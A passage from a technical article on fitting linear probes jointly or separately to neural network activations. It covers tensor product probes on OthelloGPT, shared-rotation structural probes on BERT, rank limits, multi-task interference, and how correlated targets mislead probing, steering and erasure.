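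The separate probes are 64 softmax classifiers with three coefficient vectors each. That makes 192 vectors and 98,304 coefficients. The joint probe instead represents each square by a vector u of 52 numbers and each "colour" (empty, own or opponent's) by a vector f of 2 numbers. A shared projection maps the activation x to a 52 by 2 matrix Z(x), and the score for square i and colour c is

uᵢᵀ Z(x) f꜀

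The weight on each of the 104 numbers in Z is the product of one number for the square and one for the colour, so Lee and colleagues call this a tensor product probe. It has 56,582 coefficients, nearly all of them in the shared projection.

Both kinds of probe classify about 99% of the squares correctly on activations from the seventh layer. Joint fitting had little room to improve accuracy, partly because 99% is close to the maximum, and partly because the separate fits already had little estimation error, with 295,699 training positions, or almost 600 for each dimension of the activation. The comparison can still show how far one can compress the coefficients and whether the compressed form reveals anything.

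The real saving is smaller than the difference between the two totals. Adding the same vector to all three coefficient vectors of a square leaves its softmax probabilities unchanged, so the data can determine only two directions per square. The separate probes therefore have 128 effective directions, with 65,536 coefficients. The tensor product probe has 14% fewer coefficients, and its shared space has 104 dimensions instead of 128. Lee and colleagues also tried a version with 8 numbers for each row of the board, 8 for each column and 2 for each colour. This version is also nearly perfect, but its shared space has all 128 dimensions, so it can represent any set of separate probes.

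The factored form is also similar to reduced-rank regression: it is a rank-limited fit, but with a softmax loss and rearranged coefficients. The colour vectors have two numbers per colour, which imposes no restriction because two contrasts (such as empty against occupied and own against opponent's) can express any three-way softmax. The only restriction is on the squares. Suppose each square has one row of a matrix, containing its 512 coefficients for one contrast followed by its 512 coefficients for the other. This matrix has 64 rows and 1,024 columns, and the tensor product probe limits its rank to 52, where the maximum is 64.

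Lee and colleagues argue that their tensor product probe finds structure beyond low rank. To test this, they truncated the singular value decomposition of B, the 192-column coefficient matrix of the separate probes. Accuracy fell to 85% at rank 80, which needs about as many coefficients as the tensor product probe, and returned to 99% at rank 120, which needs one and a half times as many.

The rearranged matrix seems to compress better, but the test exaggerates the difference. Truncating fitted coefficients is worse than fitting with a rank limit, as explained earlier, so a probe trained with a rank limit of 80 would probably have scored higher than 85%. Each square's three vectors also share a component that does not affect the predictions. Lee and colleagues remove this component before comparing directions, but they do not mention removing it before the truncation. If they left it in,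 it wasted some of the 80 dimensions.

### What the Othello probe reveals

Multiplying out the factors of the tensor product probe gives an ordinary coefficient vector for every square and colour. Lee and colleagues compared these vectors with those of the separate probes using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. With 64 numbers per square, the two sets agreed almost perfectly. This is expected because the joint probe is unrestricted at that size, and an unrestricted joint fit equals the separate fits.

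With 56 numbers per square, the similarities were still high, and Lee and colleagues suggest from this that separate directions may be projections of a more structured representation. However, 56 is close to the maximum of 64. Even if the 64 rows of the rearranged matrix had equal length and were perpendicular, so that they shared no structure, the best rank-56 approximation would keep seven eighths of their squared length, and the average cosine similarity would be about 0.94. High similarity at this level of compression is therefore weak evidence of shared structure.

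The vectors for the squares are more informative, because they form a rough map of the board. In the probe with 52 numbers per square, about 60% of the squares with the most similar vectors are direct neighbours on the board. Lee and colleagues also predicted the similarity of each pair of squares from the number of rows and columns between them, with an R² of 0.54.

They trained two control probes to see how much of this map comes from OthelloGPT. In one, they replaced its activations with synthetic ones, made by adding a random vector for every square and colour in a real position. The R² was 0.24, so the statistics of real games produce part of the map. In the other, the colours of the squares were random and independent, and the R² was 0.03.

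As in reduced-rank regression, the factors are not unique, so these similarities depend on how training happened to split the coefficients into factors. The controls went through comparable training, so the higher R² is less likely to be an accident of that split. The joint fit may not have been necessary to find the map, because with this much data one could probably fit the probes separately and then factorise their coefficients.

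Lee and colleagues also tested whether the directions affect the moves OthelloGPT predicts. They changed the activation to represent a board with one piece flipped or removed, then checked whether the predicted moves matched the legal moves on the new board. For the separate probes, they added the coefficient vector for the square's desired colour. For the joint probe, they calculated the required change in Z and mapped it back to the activation. On 1,000 test positions, both methods reduced the average number of wrong moves to nearly zero, even for changes to several squares at once. The researchers tried different strengths of the change for every position, which makes success easier for both methods.

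The interventions therefore show that both sets of directions affect the model's moves, and give no reason to prefer either set. Lee and colleagues do not claim that OthelloGPT computes with tensor products or stores squares and colours separately. They also note that a researcher must know in advance what structure to look for, which is easy for a board game and harder for most properties of text.

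### One rotation for several kinds of structure

In the Othello experiment, every target is the same kind of question about a different square. Limisiewicz and Mareček (2020), in *Introducing Orthogonal Constraint in Structural Probes*, tried fitting probes jointly for targets that have less in common. They used about 12,500 English training sentences and BERT large, an older transformer with 24 layers and activations of 1,024 numbers.

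Their starting point was the structural probe that Hewitt and Manning introduced in 2019. A syntax tree links each word of a sentence to the word it depends on, and the distance between two words is the number of links on the path between them. The structural probe predicts this distance from the two words' activations, x and x′. It applies a linear transformation to the difference x − x′ and takes the squared length of the result. Limisiewicz and Mareček used the singular value decomposition of the transformation to rewrite the prediction as

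Σₖ sₖ² (wₖᵀ(x − x′))²

The vectors wₖ are perpendicular and have length 1, so together they rotate the activation. Each number sₖ sets how much the direction wₖ counts. The same formula with x in place of x − x′ predicts a word's depth, its distance from the root of the tree.

For a single target, the rewritten probe can make exactly the same predictions as the original. The joint version shares the rotation between all the targets and gives each target its own scaling numbers s. Any direction one target uses must therefore be either identical or perpendicular to each direction that another uses. This does not limit the rank, because every target can still use all 1,024 directions.

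The eight targets were depth and distance in each of four structures: syntax trees, WordNet's hierarchy of word meanings (in which "dog" comes under "animal"), the positions of the words in the sentence, and random trees as a control. The researchers measured the rank correlation between predicted and true values, and reported the best layer for each target.

| Target | Trained alone | Depth and distance of one structure | All depths or all distances | All eight together |
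|---|---|---|---|---|
| Syntax, depth | 0.858 | 0.855 | 0.850 | 0.852 |
| Syntax, distance | 0.842 | 0.84 | 0.833 | 0.832 |
| Word meaning, depth | 0.882 | 0.869 | 0.885 | 0.873 |
| Word meaning, distance | 0.803 | 0.789 | 0.792 | 0.792 |
| Position, depth | 0.983 | 0.986 | 0.976 | 0.982 |
| Position, distance | 0.979 | 0.977 | 0.978 | 0.976 |

Joint training made most of the correlations slightly worse. The largest loss with all eight targets was 0.011, for distance in the hierarchy of meanings. The standard deviation between runs was 0.001 or 0.002 for syntax and up to 0.010 for word meaning, so the losses for syntax are more certain. Training a target with related targets was not noticeably better than training it with unrelated ones. The two word-meaning targets had correlations of 0.869 and 0.789 when trained only with each other, and 0.873 and 0.792 when trained with six other targets.

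The loss looks larger when measured by parsing accuracy. Limisiewicz and Mareček used the predicted distances to reconstruct the syntax trees, and the probe trained on syntactic distance alone got 82.5% of the links right, ignoring their direction. Adding syntactic depth as a target reduced this to 80.9%, and training on all eight targets reduced it to 79.0%. Accuracy fell by 3.5 percentage points in total, while rank correlation fell by 0.010.

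Joint training had some benefits. It needs about 1.06 million coefficients for the eight targets, while separate probes of the same form would need about 8.4 million. It was no faster, taking roughly 35 minutes compared with 32 minutes for the eight separate probes. Training also sets many of the scaling numbers to almost zero, and because the targets share a rotation, one can count the directions that two targets have in common.

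In the sixteenth layer, the probe for syntactic distance used 126 directions and the probe for distance in meaning used 131, with no directions in common. Syntactic distance shared 23 directions with distance in position, which makes sense because words that depend on each other are often close together. Of the 20 directions for depth in the hierarchy of meanings, 18 were also used for distance in that hierarchy. The separation between syntax and meaning held in most layers, but was weaker in the first and almost disappeared in the last.

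Limisiewicz and Mareček argue that separate probes could not have shown this, because each would have its own rotation and their directions would not correspond. But one can measure the angles between the spaces that two separate probes use, so the shared rotation is convenient but not necessary. It also restricts the result, because the two spaces can only share directions or be perpendicular. The joint probe cannot exactly represent two spaces that meet at 45 degrees, for example. If syntax and meaning overlapped in this way, the shared rotation should have reduced accuracy more than it did, so the small losses support the claim that the two are nearly perpendicular.

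### Memorising random labels

The random trees test how easily a probe fits labels unrelated to the network's representation of language, which held-out accuracy on the real targets cannot show. Hewitt and Liang (2019) had introduced this kind of check a year earlier, in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, and used it to study rank limits. They predicted 45 part-of-speech tags, such as singular noun and plural noun, from ELMo, a language model built from recurrent networks rather than a transformer. For the control, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag and used that tag wherever the word occurred. A probe can predict these tags only by recognising the word and memorising its tag.

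They call the difference between the two accuracies selectivity. A probe with high selectivity is good at the real task and bad at memorising.

| Probe | Accuracy on parts of speech | Accuracy on random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, no added rank limit | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Linear, rank 10 | 97.0% | 64.0% | 33.0 |
| Linear, 40% dropout | 97.1% | 67.3% | 29.8 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
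| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

Part of speech is a single target with 45 classes, so this experiment does not compare joint and separate probes, but the algebra is the same. The coefficient matrix has one column per class, and a rank of 10 forces the 45 classes to share ten directions. This barely reduced accuracy on the real tags but lowered it by seven percentage points on the random ones. A likely reason is that real tags resemble one another, so one direction can separate several noun tags from several verb tags, while random tags have no such groups.

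A rank limit only partly prevents memorisation, since the probe of rank 10 still got 64% of the random tags right. Dropout, which sets a random share of the inputs to zero during training, also increased the linear probe's selectivity, by about half as much as the rank limit did. For probes with hidden layers, Hewitt and Liang found that dropout did not work reliably, but that small hidden layers, weight decay and fewer training sentences did. Dropout, weight decay and fewer training sentences can also be used with separate linear probes, so reducing memorisation is not by itself a reason to fit targets jointly.

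In Limisiewicz and Mareček's experiments with random trees, sharing between targets did not consistently reduce memorisation. They measured the correlation on the training sentences, so a lower value means the probe memorised less. Training all eight targets together lowered the correlation from 0.136 to 0.107 for random depth and from 0.220 to 0.208 for random distance, but training only the four depths together raised it to 0.163 for random depth.

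Across all targets, the gap between the average correlation on real structures and on random trees was 0.673 for the original structural probe, which was trained separately for each target. Rewriting the probe with a rotation and scaling numbers raised the gap to 0.713, still with separate training, and training it jointly on all targets raised the gap to 0.726. Most of the improvement therefore came from rewriting the probe rather than from joint training.

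## How sharing can harm individual targets

An average over many targets can hide a loss on one of them. Su and colleagues make this point about DUALVIEW, so they also report how far each method falls short of the best one on its worst target. This gap in correlation averages 0.039 for the full DUALVIEW system and 0.149 for the essay-grading network GAT-AES. Their test of the rank limit reports only averages, so it can't show whether some targets lost accuracy. The algebra of reduced-rank regression shows which targets are most at risk of losing accuracy.

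### Which targets a rank limit drops

Reduced-rank regression keeps the r patterns with the largest predicted variance, summed over all the targets. Suppose the activations are whitened, with variance 1 in every dimension, and the three targets are standardised. A linear probe can reach an R² of 0.5 on each of targets 1 and 2, using the same direction for both, and 0.3 on target 3, using an orthogonal direction. The predicted variance is 1.0 along the shared direction and 0.3 along the other, so a fit with r = 1 keeps only the shared direction. The R² of target 3 then falls to 0 and the mean R² falls from 0.43 to 0.33, however many texts there are.

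A joint fit can also drop the direction that predicts a strongly encoded target. If ten targets share a direction and each has an R² of 0.1, their total predicted variance is 1.0, which outweighs a single isolated target with an R² of 0.9.

Sharing does less harm when a target's direction partly overlaps the shared one. If the direction for target 3 is at 60 degrees to the shared one, R² for target 3 falls from 0.30 to 0.12, while R² for targets 1 and 2 falls by only 0.01 each.

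Which targets the fit keeps also depends on their units. Doubling the scale of target 3 multiplies its predicted variance by four, to 1.2. The fit then keeps target 3 and drops the other two, and the mean R² is 0.1. Rescaling doesn't change the information in the activations or labels, but it does change which targets the fit drops. Standardising the targets is therefore also a choice about which of them to favour.

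Whether losing its direction makes a target worse off depends on how good its separate probe would have been. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Analysis of Information Transfer from Heterogeneous Sources via Precise High-dimensional Asymptotics*, derive the error of each target when all the targets have labels on the same texts and n exceeds d. In large problems, the expected squared error for target j, compared with the ideal probe, approaches

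(signal lost to the rank limit) + hⱼσ²d/(n − d)

Here σ² is the residual variance, assumed equal for all targets, and hⱼ is the j-th diagonal entry of VVᵀ. These entries lie between 0 and 1 and add up to r. A separate least-squares probe loses no signal and has an error of σ²d/(n − d), so the joint fit harms target j when the signal it loses exceeds (1 − hⱼ)σ²d/(n − d).

In the example, h is 0.5 for targets 1 and 2, which keep all their signal and lose half their variance. For target 3, h is 0, so it loses a signal of 0.3 and avoids a variance of 0.7d/(n − d). The rank limit therefore harms target 3 once n exceeds 3.3d. With fewer texts, the least-squares probe for target 3 would do worse than the mean, so predicting the mean is an improvement. A ridge probe with the best penalty for target 3 would still do slightly better than the mean, so the rank limit always does harm compared with that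 probe.

### Competition for a shared layer

Wu, Zhang and Ré (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Information Transfer in Multi-Task Learning*, study the same kind of model but allow each target to have its own texts. The shared layer projects the activations to r numbers. They prove that here too, the targets need not affect one another when r is at least the number of targets, because the layer can contain every separate probe. The targets can interfere with one another when r is smaller.

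They also tested the width of the shared layer on six text classification tasks. They trained the whole model, an LSTM (a type of recurrent network), including its word vectors. A shared network worked best with a width of 100, while the best widths of the six separate networks added up to 1,205.

| Task | Accuracy, separate networks | Accuracy, shared network |
|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (SST) | 82.3% | 90.8% |
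| Film reviews (MR) | 76.4% | 96.0% |
| Customer reviews | 73.2% | 78.7% |
| Opinion polarity | 86.7% | 87.0% |
| Subjective or objective sentence | 91.5% | 89.5% |
| Type of question | 85.7% | 78.7% |

The two tasks that lost accuracy are the two that don't concern sentiment or opinion polarity, which fits the account of isolated targets. The gains on film reviews are probably inflated, because SST is an extension of MR and Wu and colleagues split each data set at random, so the shared network may have trained on some of its test sentences. On the other four tasks, accuracy fell by 0.8 percentage points on average.

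### Loss weights

When all targets have labels on the same texts, Wu and colleagues can describe the best shared layer exactly. If αⱼ is the weight on the squared error of target j, the layer keeps the r directions that best fit the rescaled targets √αⱼyⱼ. Giving a target a loss weight of 4 is therefore equivalent to doubling its values. In the three-target example with r = 1, the layer keeps target 3's direction only if that target's weight is above 3.3, and it then drops the direction that targets 1 and 2 share. The two directions are orthogonal, so no weight gives all three targets a useful probe.

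Wu and colleagues use this result to choose weights when some labels are noisy:

1. For each target, compute cⱼ = Xᵀyⱼ, which measures how strongly its labels vary with each number in the activation.
2. Take the singular value decomposition of the vectors cⱼ and keep the r leading directions.
3. Set αⱼ to the length of the projection of cⱼ onto those directions.

A target with random labels tends to have a short projection and so gets a low weight.

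They tested the scheme on ChestX-ray14, a set of 112,120 chest X-rays labelled for 14 diseases. They fine-tuned a 121-layer convolutional network and measured the AUC, the probability that an image with the disease gets a higher score than one without it. The scheme's weights raised the average AUC by 0.4 percentage points over equal weights, and by 0.1 over an earlier method that learns the weights during training. In a second test, they took ten random pairs of diseases and, in each pair, replaced 20% of one disease's labels with random ones. The gains were 1.0 points over equal weights and 0.4 over the earlier method.

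The method doesn't distinguish a noisy target from an isolated one. In the three-target example with r = 1, the weights are in the ratio 0.71 to 0.71 to 0, so the scheme discards target 3 even though its labels are good. With r = 2 the ratio is 0.71 to 0.71 to 0.55, which still favours the two targets that already had an advantage. The scheme suits data with suspect labels, but it makes matters worse for a clean target that has little in common with the rest.

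### Targets labelled on different texts

Labels for different targets often come from different texts. For example, experts might score accuracy on translated news and fluency on translated conversations. The activations then have a different covariance matrix for each target, and sharing can do harm even if the true coefficient vectors are nearly equal.

Wu and colleagues simulated this with 100-dimensional activations, two targets and r = 1. The true coefficient vectors had a cosine similarity of 0.96. On the texts for the target of interest, a tenth of the dimensions had a standard deviation 100 times that of the others. Joint fitting improved predictions for this target when the same dimensions varied most on the other target's texts. When a different tenth varied most, it made them worse until the other target's data set became large.

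Cosine similarity is a poor guide here because it ignores how the activations vary. For example, the coefficient vectors (1, 0) for fluency and (0.96, 0.28) for accuracy also have a cosine of 0.96. If the second activation number has five times the standard deviation of the first on the fluency texts, the two probes' predictions on those texts have a correlation of only 0.57. Even after the best rescaling, the accuracy probe's predictions account for only 32% of the variance in the fluency probe's predictions.

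Which coefficients the shared probe adopts depends on both data sets. If the activation numbers are uncorrelated, pooling the texts gives each coefficient the value

b = (n₁s₁b₁ + n₂s₂b₂)/(n₁s₁ + n₂s₂)

where s₁ and s₂ are the variances of that number on the accuracy and fluency texts, and b₁ and b₂ are the coefficients that would suit each target. The accuracy texts take over any coefficient for which n₁s₁ is much larger than n₂s₂. This hurts fluency if the two coefficients differ and the number also varies substantially on the fluency texts.

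Wu and colleagues prove that a large second data set can give a good probe for the first target. The main condition is that the sine of the angle between the two coefficient vectors, times the ratio of the largest to the smallest singular value of the first target's activations, is at most 1/3. If the cosine of the angle is 0.96, the sine is 0.28, so the largest singular value can be at most 1.2 times the smallest. The ratio is much larger for activations that are nearly constant in some directions, so the theorem gives little assurance that sharing will work for probes.

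A difference in covariance between the data sets is not always harmful. Yang and colleagues show that when the two coefficient vectors are identical, the effect depends on which data set is larger. Suppose half of the activation dimensions have 100 times as much variance on the accuracy texts as on the fluency texts, and the other half have a hundredth as much. With many more texts than dimensions, the formula above gives the share of the separate fluency probe's variance that remains after pooling.

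| Accuracy texts per fluency text | Same covariance | Different covariances |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91% | 55% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 10 | 9% | 45% |

A small accuracy data set is more useful when its variation is concentrated in some directions, because it can then determine the coefficients for those directions well. A large one would determine all the coefficients well if its covariance matched, so the mismatch removes most of the benefit of its size.

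Wu and colleagues propose checking for mismatch before fitting with a similarity score that needs no labels. Apart from a step that drops minor directions, the score is the square root of tr(Σ₁Σ₂)/(tr Σ₁ · tr Σ₂), where Σ₁ and Σ₂ are the covariance matrices of the two data sets. Identical covariances generally score below 1. For example, if all 100 dimensions have equal variance in both data sets, the score is 0.1. Dividing tr(Σ₁Σ₂) by the square root of tr(Σ₁²) · tr(Σ₂²) instead gives a measure that equals 1 whenever the matrices match.

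One remedy for mismatch is to insert a trainable d by d matrix for each target before the shared layer. On five language tasks, this raised the average score of BERT large by 2.35 points. BERT's weights stayed frozen, but the matrices acted on its input embeddings and so changed its activations. The extra trainable coefficients may also account for part of the gain. In a linear probe, such a matrix would undo the sharing, because without restrictions it can turn the shared coefficient vector into any other vector, which gives each target a separate probe.

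### Unequal sample sizes and noisy labels

Even when the covariances match, a large data set for one target can overwhelm a small one for another. Yang and colleagues work out when this happens for two targets and r = 1, assuming that each true coefficient vector is a common vector plus its own random part. As with averaging two coefficients, pooling reduces variance but adds bias, and the balance depends on the squared distance between the two coefficient vectors.

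Their simulations use d = 100, 300 fluency texts, and a residual variance of 0.25. A separate least-squares probe then has an expected squared error of 0.125 beyond the residual variance. Their formula gives the following results as the number of accuracy texts grows.

| Squared distance between coefficient vectors | Effect of accuracy texts on the fluency probe |
|---|---|
| 0.08 | Any number helps |
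| 0.18 | Up to about 840 help, more do harm |
| 0.245 | Up to about 320 help, more do harm |
| 0.405 | Any number does harm |

With unlimited texts for accuracy, the shared probe becomes the accuracy probe, and its error on fluency equals the squared distance. Sharing is therefore safe at every sample size only if the squared distance is at most 0.125, the error of the separate probe.

This suggests adding the other target's data gradually and stopping when validation accuracy falls. On 15 pairs of text classification tasks, Yang and colleagues found that small neural networks trained this way matched the accuracy of ordinary joint training with about a third of the compute. Linear probes take so little compute to train that this saving hardly matters, and it is simpler to keep all the texts and tune the weight on the second target's loss. In simulations with d = 50 and 100 examples per target,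 a shared fit with a tuned weight and a ridge penalty beat separate least squares, separate ridge regression and a weighted average of the two separate probes.

The theory assumes equally noisy labels, but it extends easily to unequal noise if the true coefficient vectors are identical and the covariances match. Pooling then harms the fluency probe when the residual variance of accuracy is more than about 2 + n₁/n₂ times that of fluency. With equal sample sizes, for example, accuracy labels with four times the noise variance make the fluency probe worse, even though both sets of labels measure the same thing. Weighting each text by the inverse of its residual variance removes this problem, provided that variance can be estimated reasonably well from held-out texts.

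In *Multi-Task Learning for Metal Alloy Property Prediction*, Kang (2025) trained small neural networks on 21 features of each alloy. The data were extremely imbalanced, with 52,388 measurements of electrical resistivity, 800 of hardness and 840 of whether an alloy can form a glass. The three properties were mostly measured on different alloys.

| Property | R², separate networks | R², shared network |
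|---|---|---|
| Resistivity | 0.897 | 0.842 |
| Hardness | 0.832 | 0.724 |

A more elaborate version that learns how the properties are related did even worse on hardness, with an R² of 0.694. Sample size can't be the only cause of these results, because resistivity also lost accuracy despite having 65 times as many examples as hardness. The loss weights may be part of the cause. According to the formulas, Kang averages the loss over the labelled alloys for each property, which already corrects for sample size, and then multiplies the hardness loss by 65, which would give hardness far more weight than resistivity.

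Kang also tried gradient projection, which removes the part of one target's training step that directly opposes another's. This raised the R² for hardness to 0.855, slightly above that of the separate network. The explanation is less clear, because Kang attributes the harm to gradients at angles of 66 to 75 degrees, but steps less than 90 degrees apart do not oppose each other, so projection leaves them unchanged. Projection also does not address the losses in reduced-rank regression, which has an exact solution and whose losses come from the rank limit itself.

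### What the remedies achieve

The table roughly compares the remedies on the three-target example, assuming d = 100, n = 1,000 and activation dimensions that are uncorrelated in the training texts.

| Method | Held-out R², targets 1 and 2 | Held-out R², target 3 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate ridge probes | 0.455 | 0.243 | 0.384 |
| Rank 1 | 0.475 | 0 | 0.317 |
| Rank 1, weight 4 on target 3 | 0 | 0.230 | 0.077 |
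| Rank 2 | 0.475 | 0.230 | 0.393 |
| Rank 1 plus a private term | 0.462 | 0.240 | 0.388 |
| Targets 1 and 2 together, 3 alone | 0.475 | 0.243 | 0.398 |

A higher rank is the natural remedy when the targets fall into a few groups, each with its own direction. It works less well when each target combines a part common to all targets with an unrelated part of its own. For that case, Yang and colleagues prove that a rank between 1 and the number of targets is never the best choice on average. Rank 1 is best if the unrelated parts are small compared with the estimation error, and separate probes are best otherwise. The only direct evidence on frozen language-model activations is a comparison by Su and colleagues, in which removing the rank limit made almost no difference on average.

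**A private term** gives each target its own coefficients in addition to the shared ones, so that B = UVᵀ + S. S has a ridge penalty λ‖S‖², because without it S could hold all the separate probes and the shared part would be redundant. In the whitened example, the solution is the rank-r fit plus a fraction n/(n + λ) of what the rank limit removed. The private term therefore restores most of the signal for target 3, along with some noise for the other two. The table uses λ = 400, which gives the best mean.

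The closest test on frozen activations is a rank-limited version of DUALVIEW that gives each target a private focused vector. It did no better than the version with a shared vector. But DUALVIEW's two parts read different activations, so this result is only weak evidence about a private term on the same activation.

**Grouping the targets** does best in the example because it uses the true structure, which a researcher would have to discover. Standley and colleagues made this problem prominent in computer vision by studying which tasks to learn together. Kang cites their study as finding that many seemingly related tasks harm one another, and Wu and colleagues note that its method takes a lot of computation. Later work has looked for methods that need less computation. Ayman, Mukhopadhyay and Laszka (2026) predict which tasks have an affinity for each other, and Jeong and Yoon (2025) update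 selected groups of tasks during training. This work concerns training whole networks.

Linear probes take little compute to fit, so it is practical to try many groupings of targets. Four targets can be grouped in 15 ways and seven in 877. But the best of 877 validation scores is partly due to luck, so with more than a few targets it is safer to compare a handful of groupings chosen in advance. Grouping targets by label correlation is unreliable, since labels can be correlated when the probes are unrelated.

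**Loss weights** determine which targets the shared directions fit, but they can't add another direction. They are most useful when the targets differ in label noise, importance or sample size. Wu and colleagues tested them only on networks trained end to end, as did Kang. Su and colleagues leave reweighting the targets in DUALVIEW to future work.

**Falling back to separate probes** requires no assumption about which targets are related, and a researcher can do it for only some of them. For example, keeping the joint probe for targets 1 and 2 and using a separate ridge probe for target 3 gives the last row of the table. If target 3 has noisy labels or was labeled on different texts from the other two, the researcher should refit the joint probe without target 3, because its data may already have moved the shared directions.

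## How correlated targets make joint probes misleading

When two targets are correlated in the training data, a probe can predict one from information about the other. The probe can therefore score well on a target that the network does not encode, whether the fit is separate or joint. A joint fit can also merge the two targets even when the network encodes them in different directions.

### A target the network does not encode

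Suppose the activation encodes target 1 perfectly and has no further information about target 2, but the two sets of labels have a correlation of 0.8. With both targets scaled to variance 1,

y₂ = 0.8y₁ + 0.6e

where e has variance 1 and is independent of the activation. The best linear probe for target 2 predicts 0.8y₁. Its error is 0.6e, which has variance 0.36, so its R² is 0.64. On a balanced test set, where the two targets vary independently, the error y₂ − 0.8y₁ has variance 1 + 0.64 and R² is −0.64. For any label correlation c, the two values are c² and −c².

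Training on more texts does not help, because 0.8y₁ is the best prediction of target 2 on data like the training data. Joint fitting can make the result look more convincing. Both columns of the true B are multiples of the direction for target 1, so a rank-1 fit has the right form, and the labels for target 1 help it reach an R² of 0.64 on target 2 with fewer texts. A researcher would then see that joint fitting helps and that the selected rank is 1, even though the network encodes only target 1.

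Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, tried to measure how much probes rely on such correlations, using an image network and 148 kinds of object. For example, they trained a probe on 50 images with horses and 50 without. They then collected 50 horse-free images that this probe had misclassified, and trained a second probe to tell them from the original horse-free images. Although its training images didn't contain the object, the second kind of probe identified the object in new images with 74% accuracy on average, compared with 81% for the first kind. The two probes' coefficient vectors had an average cosine similarity of 0.62.

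High accuracy is therefore weak evidence that a probe has found its target, but the experiment probably overstates the role of spurious correlations. The first probe selected the images for the second, so the second partly learns to copy the first. This would happen even if the first probe had found exactly the right direction, because images without horses also vary along that direction.

### Two targets merged into one direction

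Now suppose the network encodes both targets without noise, in perpendicular directions. The activation consists of two numbers, x₁ = y₁ and x₂ = y₂, which have a correlation of 0.8 in the training texts. This is the earlier case of translators who do both things well, but without the rating noise. Least-squares probes fitted separately to y₁ and y₂ have coefficients (1, 0) and (0, 1). They predict perfectly on any data, and their cosine similarity is 0.

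A rank-1 joint probe again keeps only the sum of the two targets, so it predicts both by their average, (y₁ + y₂)/2. The error for target 1 is (y₁ − y₂)/2, and its variance is

(1 + 1 − 2 × 0.8)/4 = 0.1

so R² is 0.9. On a balanced test set, the variance is (1 + 1)/4 = 0.5 and R² is 0.5. The two coefficient vectors are identical, so their cosine is 1.

The table adds two kinds of separate probe that also favour directions with high variance.

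| Probe | Coefficients for target 1 | R², correlated data | R², balanced data | Cosine between the two probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate, least squares | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Separate, ridge with λ = 0.2n | (0.70, 0.20) | 0.97 | 0.87 | 0.53 |
| Separate, partial least squares with one component | (0.56, 0.45) | 0.92 | 0.61 | 0.98 |
| Joint, rank 1 | (0.50, 0.50) | 0.90 | 0.50 | 1 |

Ridge shrinks the difference between the targets more than their sum, because the difference has less variance. Partial least squares starts from the direction Xᵀy₁, which here is (1, 0.8). Both separate methods can still recover the right answer, which the rank-1 probe can't do. Ridge recovers it as the penalty becomes small relative to n, and partial least squares can recover it with a second component.

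Noise in the activation makes the two faults harder to tell apart. If each activation number equals its target plus independent noise of variance 0.5, the best separate probe for target 1 has coefficients (0.53, 0.25) even with unlimited data. The second activation number helps because it gives additional, indirect information about target 1. The two separate probes have a cosine of 0.76, although the network encodes the targets in perpendicular directions.

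In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) varied the correlation between labels. They generated 382,459 sentences labelled for voice, tense, sentiment and subject area, and repeated some of them so that, for example, positive sentiment and science occurred together more often. They then trained separate logistic probes on two small language models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B. The probes' outputs tracked the test labels equally well at training correlations up to about 0.5, but less well above that. With so many sentences, estimation error is unlikely to be the main cause of the decline, so the probes were probably relying partly on the correlated concept.

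### What the coefficients and the rank reveal

At rank 1, all jointly fitted probes have a cosine of 1 or −1 with one another by construction. At higher ranks, their cosines should be compared with those of random vectors in r dimensions, which have a typical magnitude of 1/√r. This is 0.71 for r = 2, compared with 0.02 for separate vectors in 2,560 dimensions. A cosine of 0.6 between two targets' probes in a rank-2 fit is therefore unremarkable.

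A low selected rank can also reflect the labels. When noise makes up half of each score's variance in the translation example, dropping the difference between accuracy and fluency loses a signal of 0.2 but avoids an estimation error of d/(n − d), by the formula from the previous section. Without a ridge penalty, rank 1 therefore predicts better on average until n exceeds 6d, which is about 15,400 texts for d = 2,560. Below that number, rank 1 is the right choice for cross-validation, even though the network uses two directions. If d is at least n and there is no penalty, the labels alone determine which patterns the fit keeps, as explained earlier.

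Low cosines between separately fitted probes don't prove that the targets are independent either. *Decomposing and Steering Functional Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2026) fits probes for six properties in each of five models. The average cosine between the probes is below 0.06 in magnitude, and the largest is 0.25. The paper takes this as confirmation that the properties are structurally independent. But estimation error also pushes cosines towards zero. If three quarters of each probe vector's squared length is independent noise, a true cosine of 0.8 appears as 0.2. In the same study, a single component accounts for 68% to 97% of the variance in the average activation differences for the six properties. A rank-2 joint fit to these six targets would have produced large cosines and suggested the opposite conclusion.

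### Steering and erasing

Researchers often add a probe's direction to the activation to change the network's behaviour, or remove it to make the network ignore a property. In the noise-free example, suppose later layers read target 1 from x₁ and target 2 from x₂. Raising the joint probe's prediction for target 1 by one unit along the probe's own direction requires adding (1, 1) to the activation, which raises both targets by one unit. Adding the separate least-squares direction, (1, 0), changes only target 1.

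Erasure is easier to misjudge. The table shows what a new probe could still predict after a projection removes one direction from the activation.

| Direction removed | Target 1, correlated data | Target 1, balanced data | Target 2, correlated data | Target 2, balanced data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), from the separate probe | 0.64 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| (0.5, 0.5), from the joint probe | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.50 |

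Removing the separate direction erases target 1 completely, while removing the joint direction leaves half of the information about target 1 in the activation and destroys half of the information about target 2. The joint direction still seems to work better on data like the training data, because removing it leaves an R² of only 0.10 for target 1. After the separate direction is removed, a new probe can still use target 2 to predict target 1 with an R² of 0.64.

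Even a correct separate probe can be the wrong vector to add to an activation. Suppose that raising target 1 by one unit moves the activation by (1, 0), and raising target 2 by one unit moves it by (0.6, 0.8). A probe for target 1 must be unaffected by the second movement, so its coefficients are (1, −0.75). Adding that vector to the activation would raise target 1 by 1.56 and lower target 2 by 0.94. *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (2025) distinguishes the direction that separates two classes from the direction in which the activation moves. In the ideal case, subtracting the activations of paired inputs that differ only in the property of interest gives the direction of movement.

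Separate directions are also not enough to steer one concept without affecting others. Mueller and colleagues steered features from sparse autoencoders, networks that represent each activation with a few features from a large set. Most features responded to a single concept, and the effects of two features hardly interacted, but changing one feature often affected several concepts.

### Birth years and career starts

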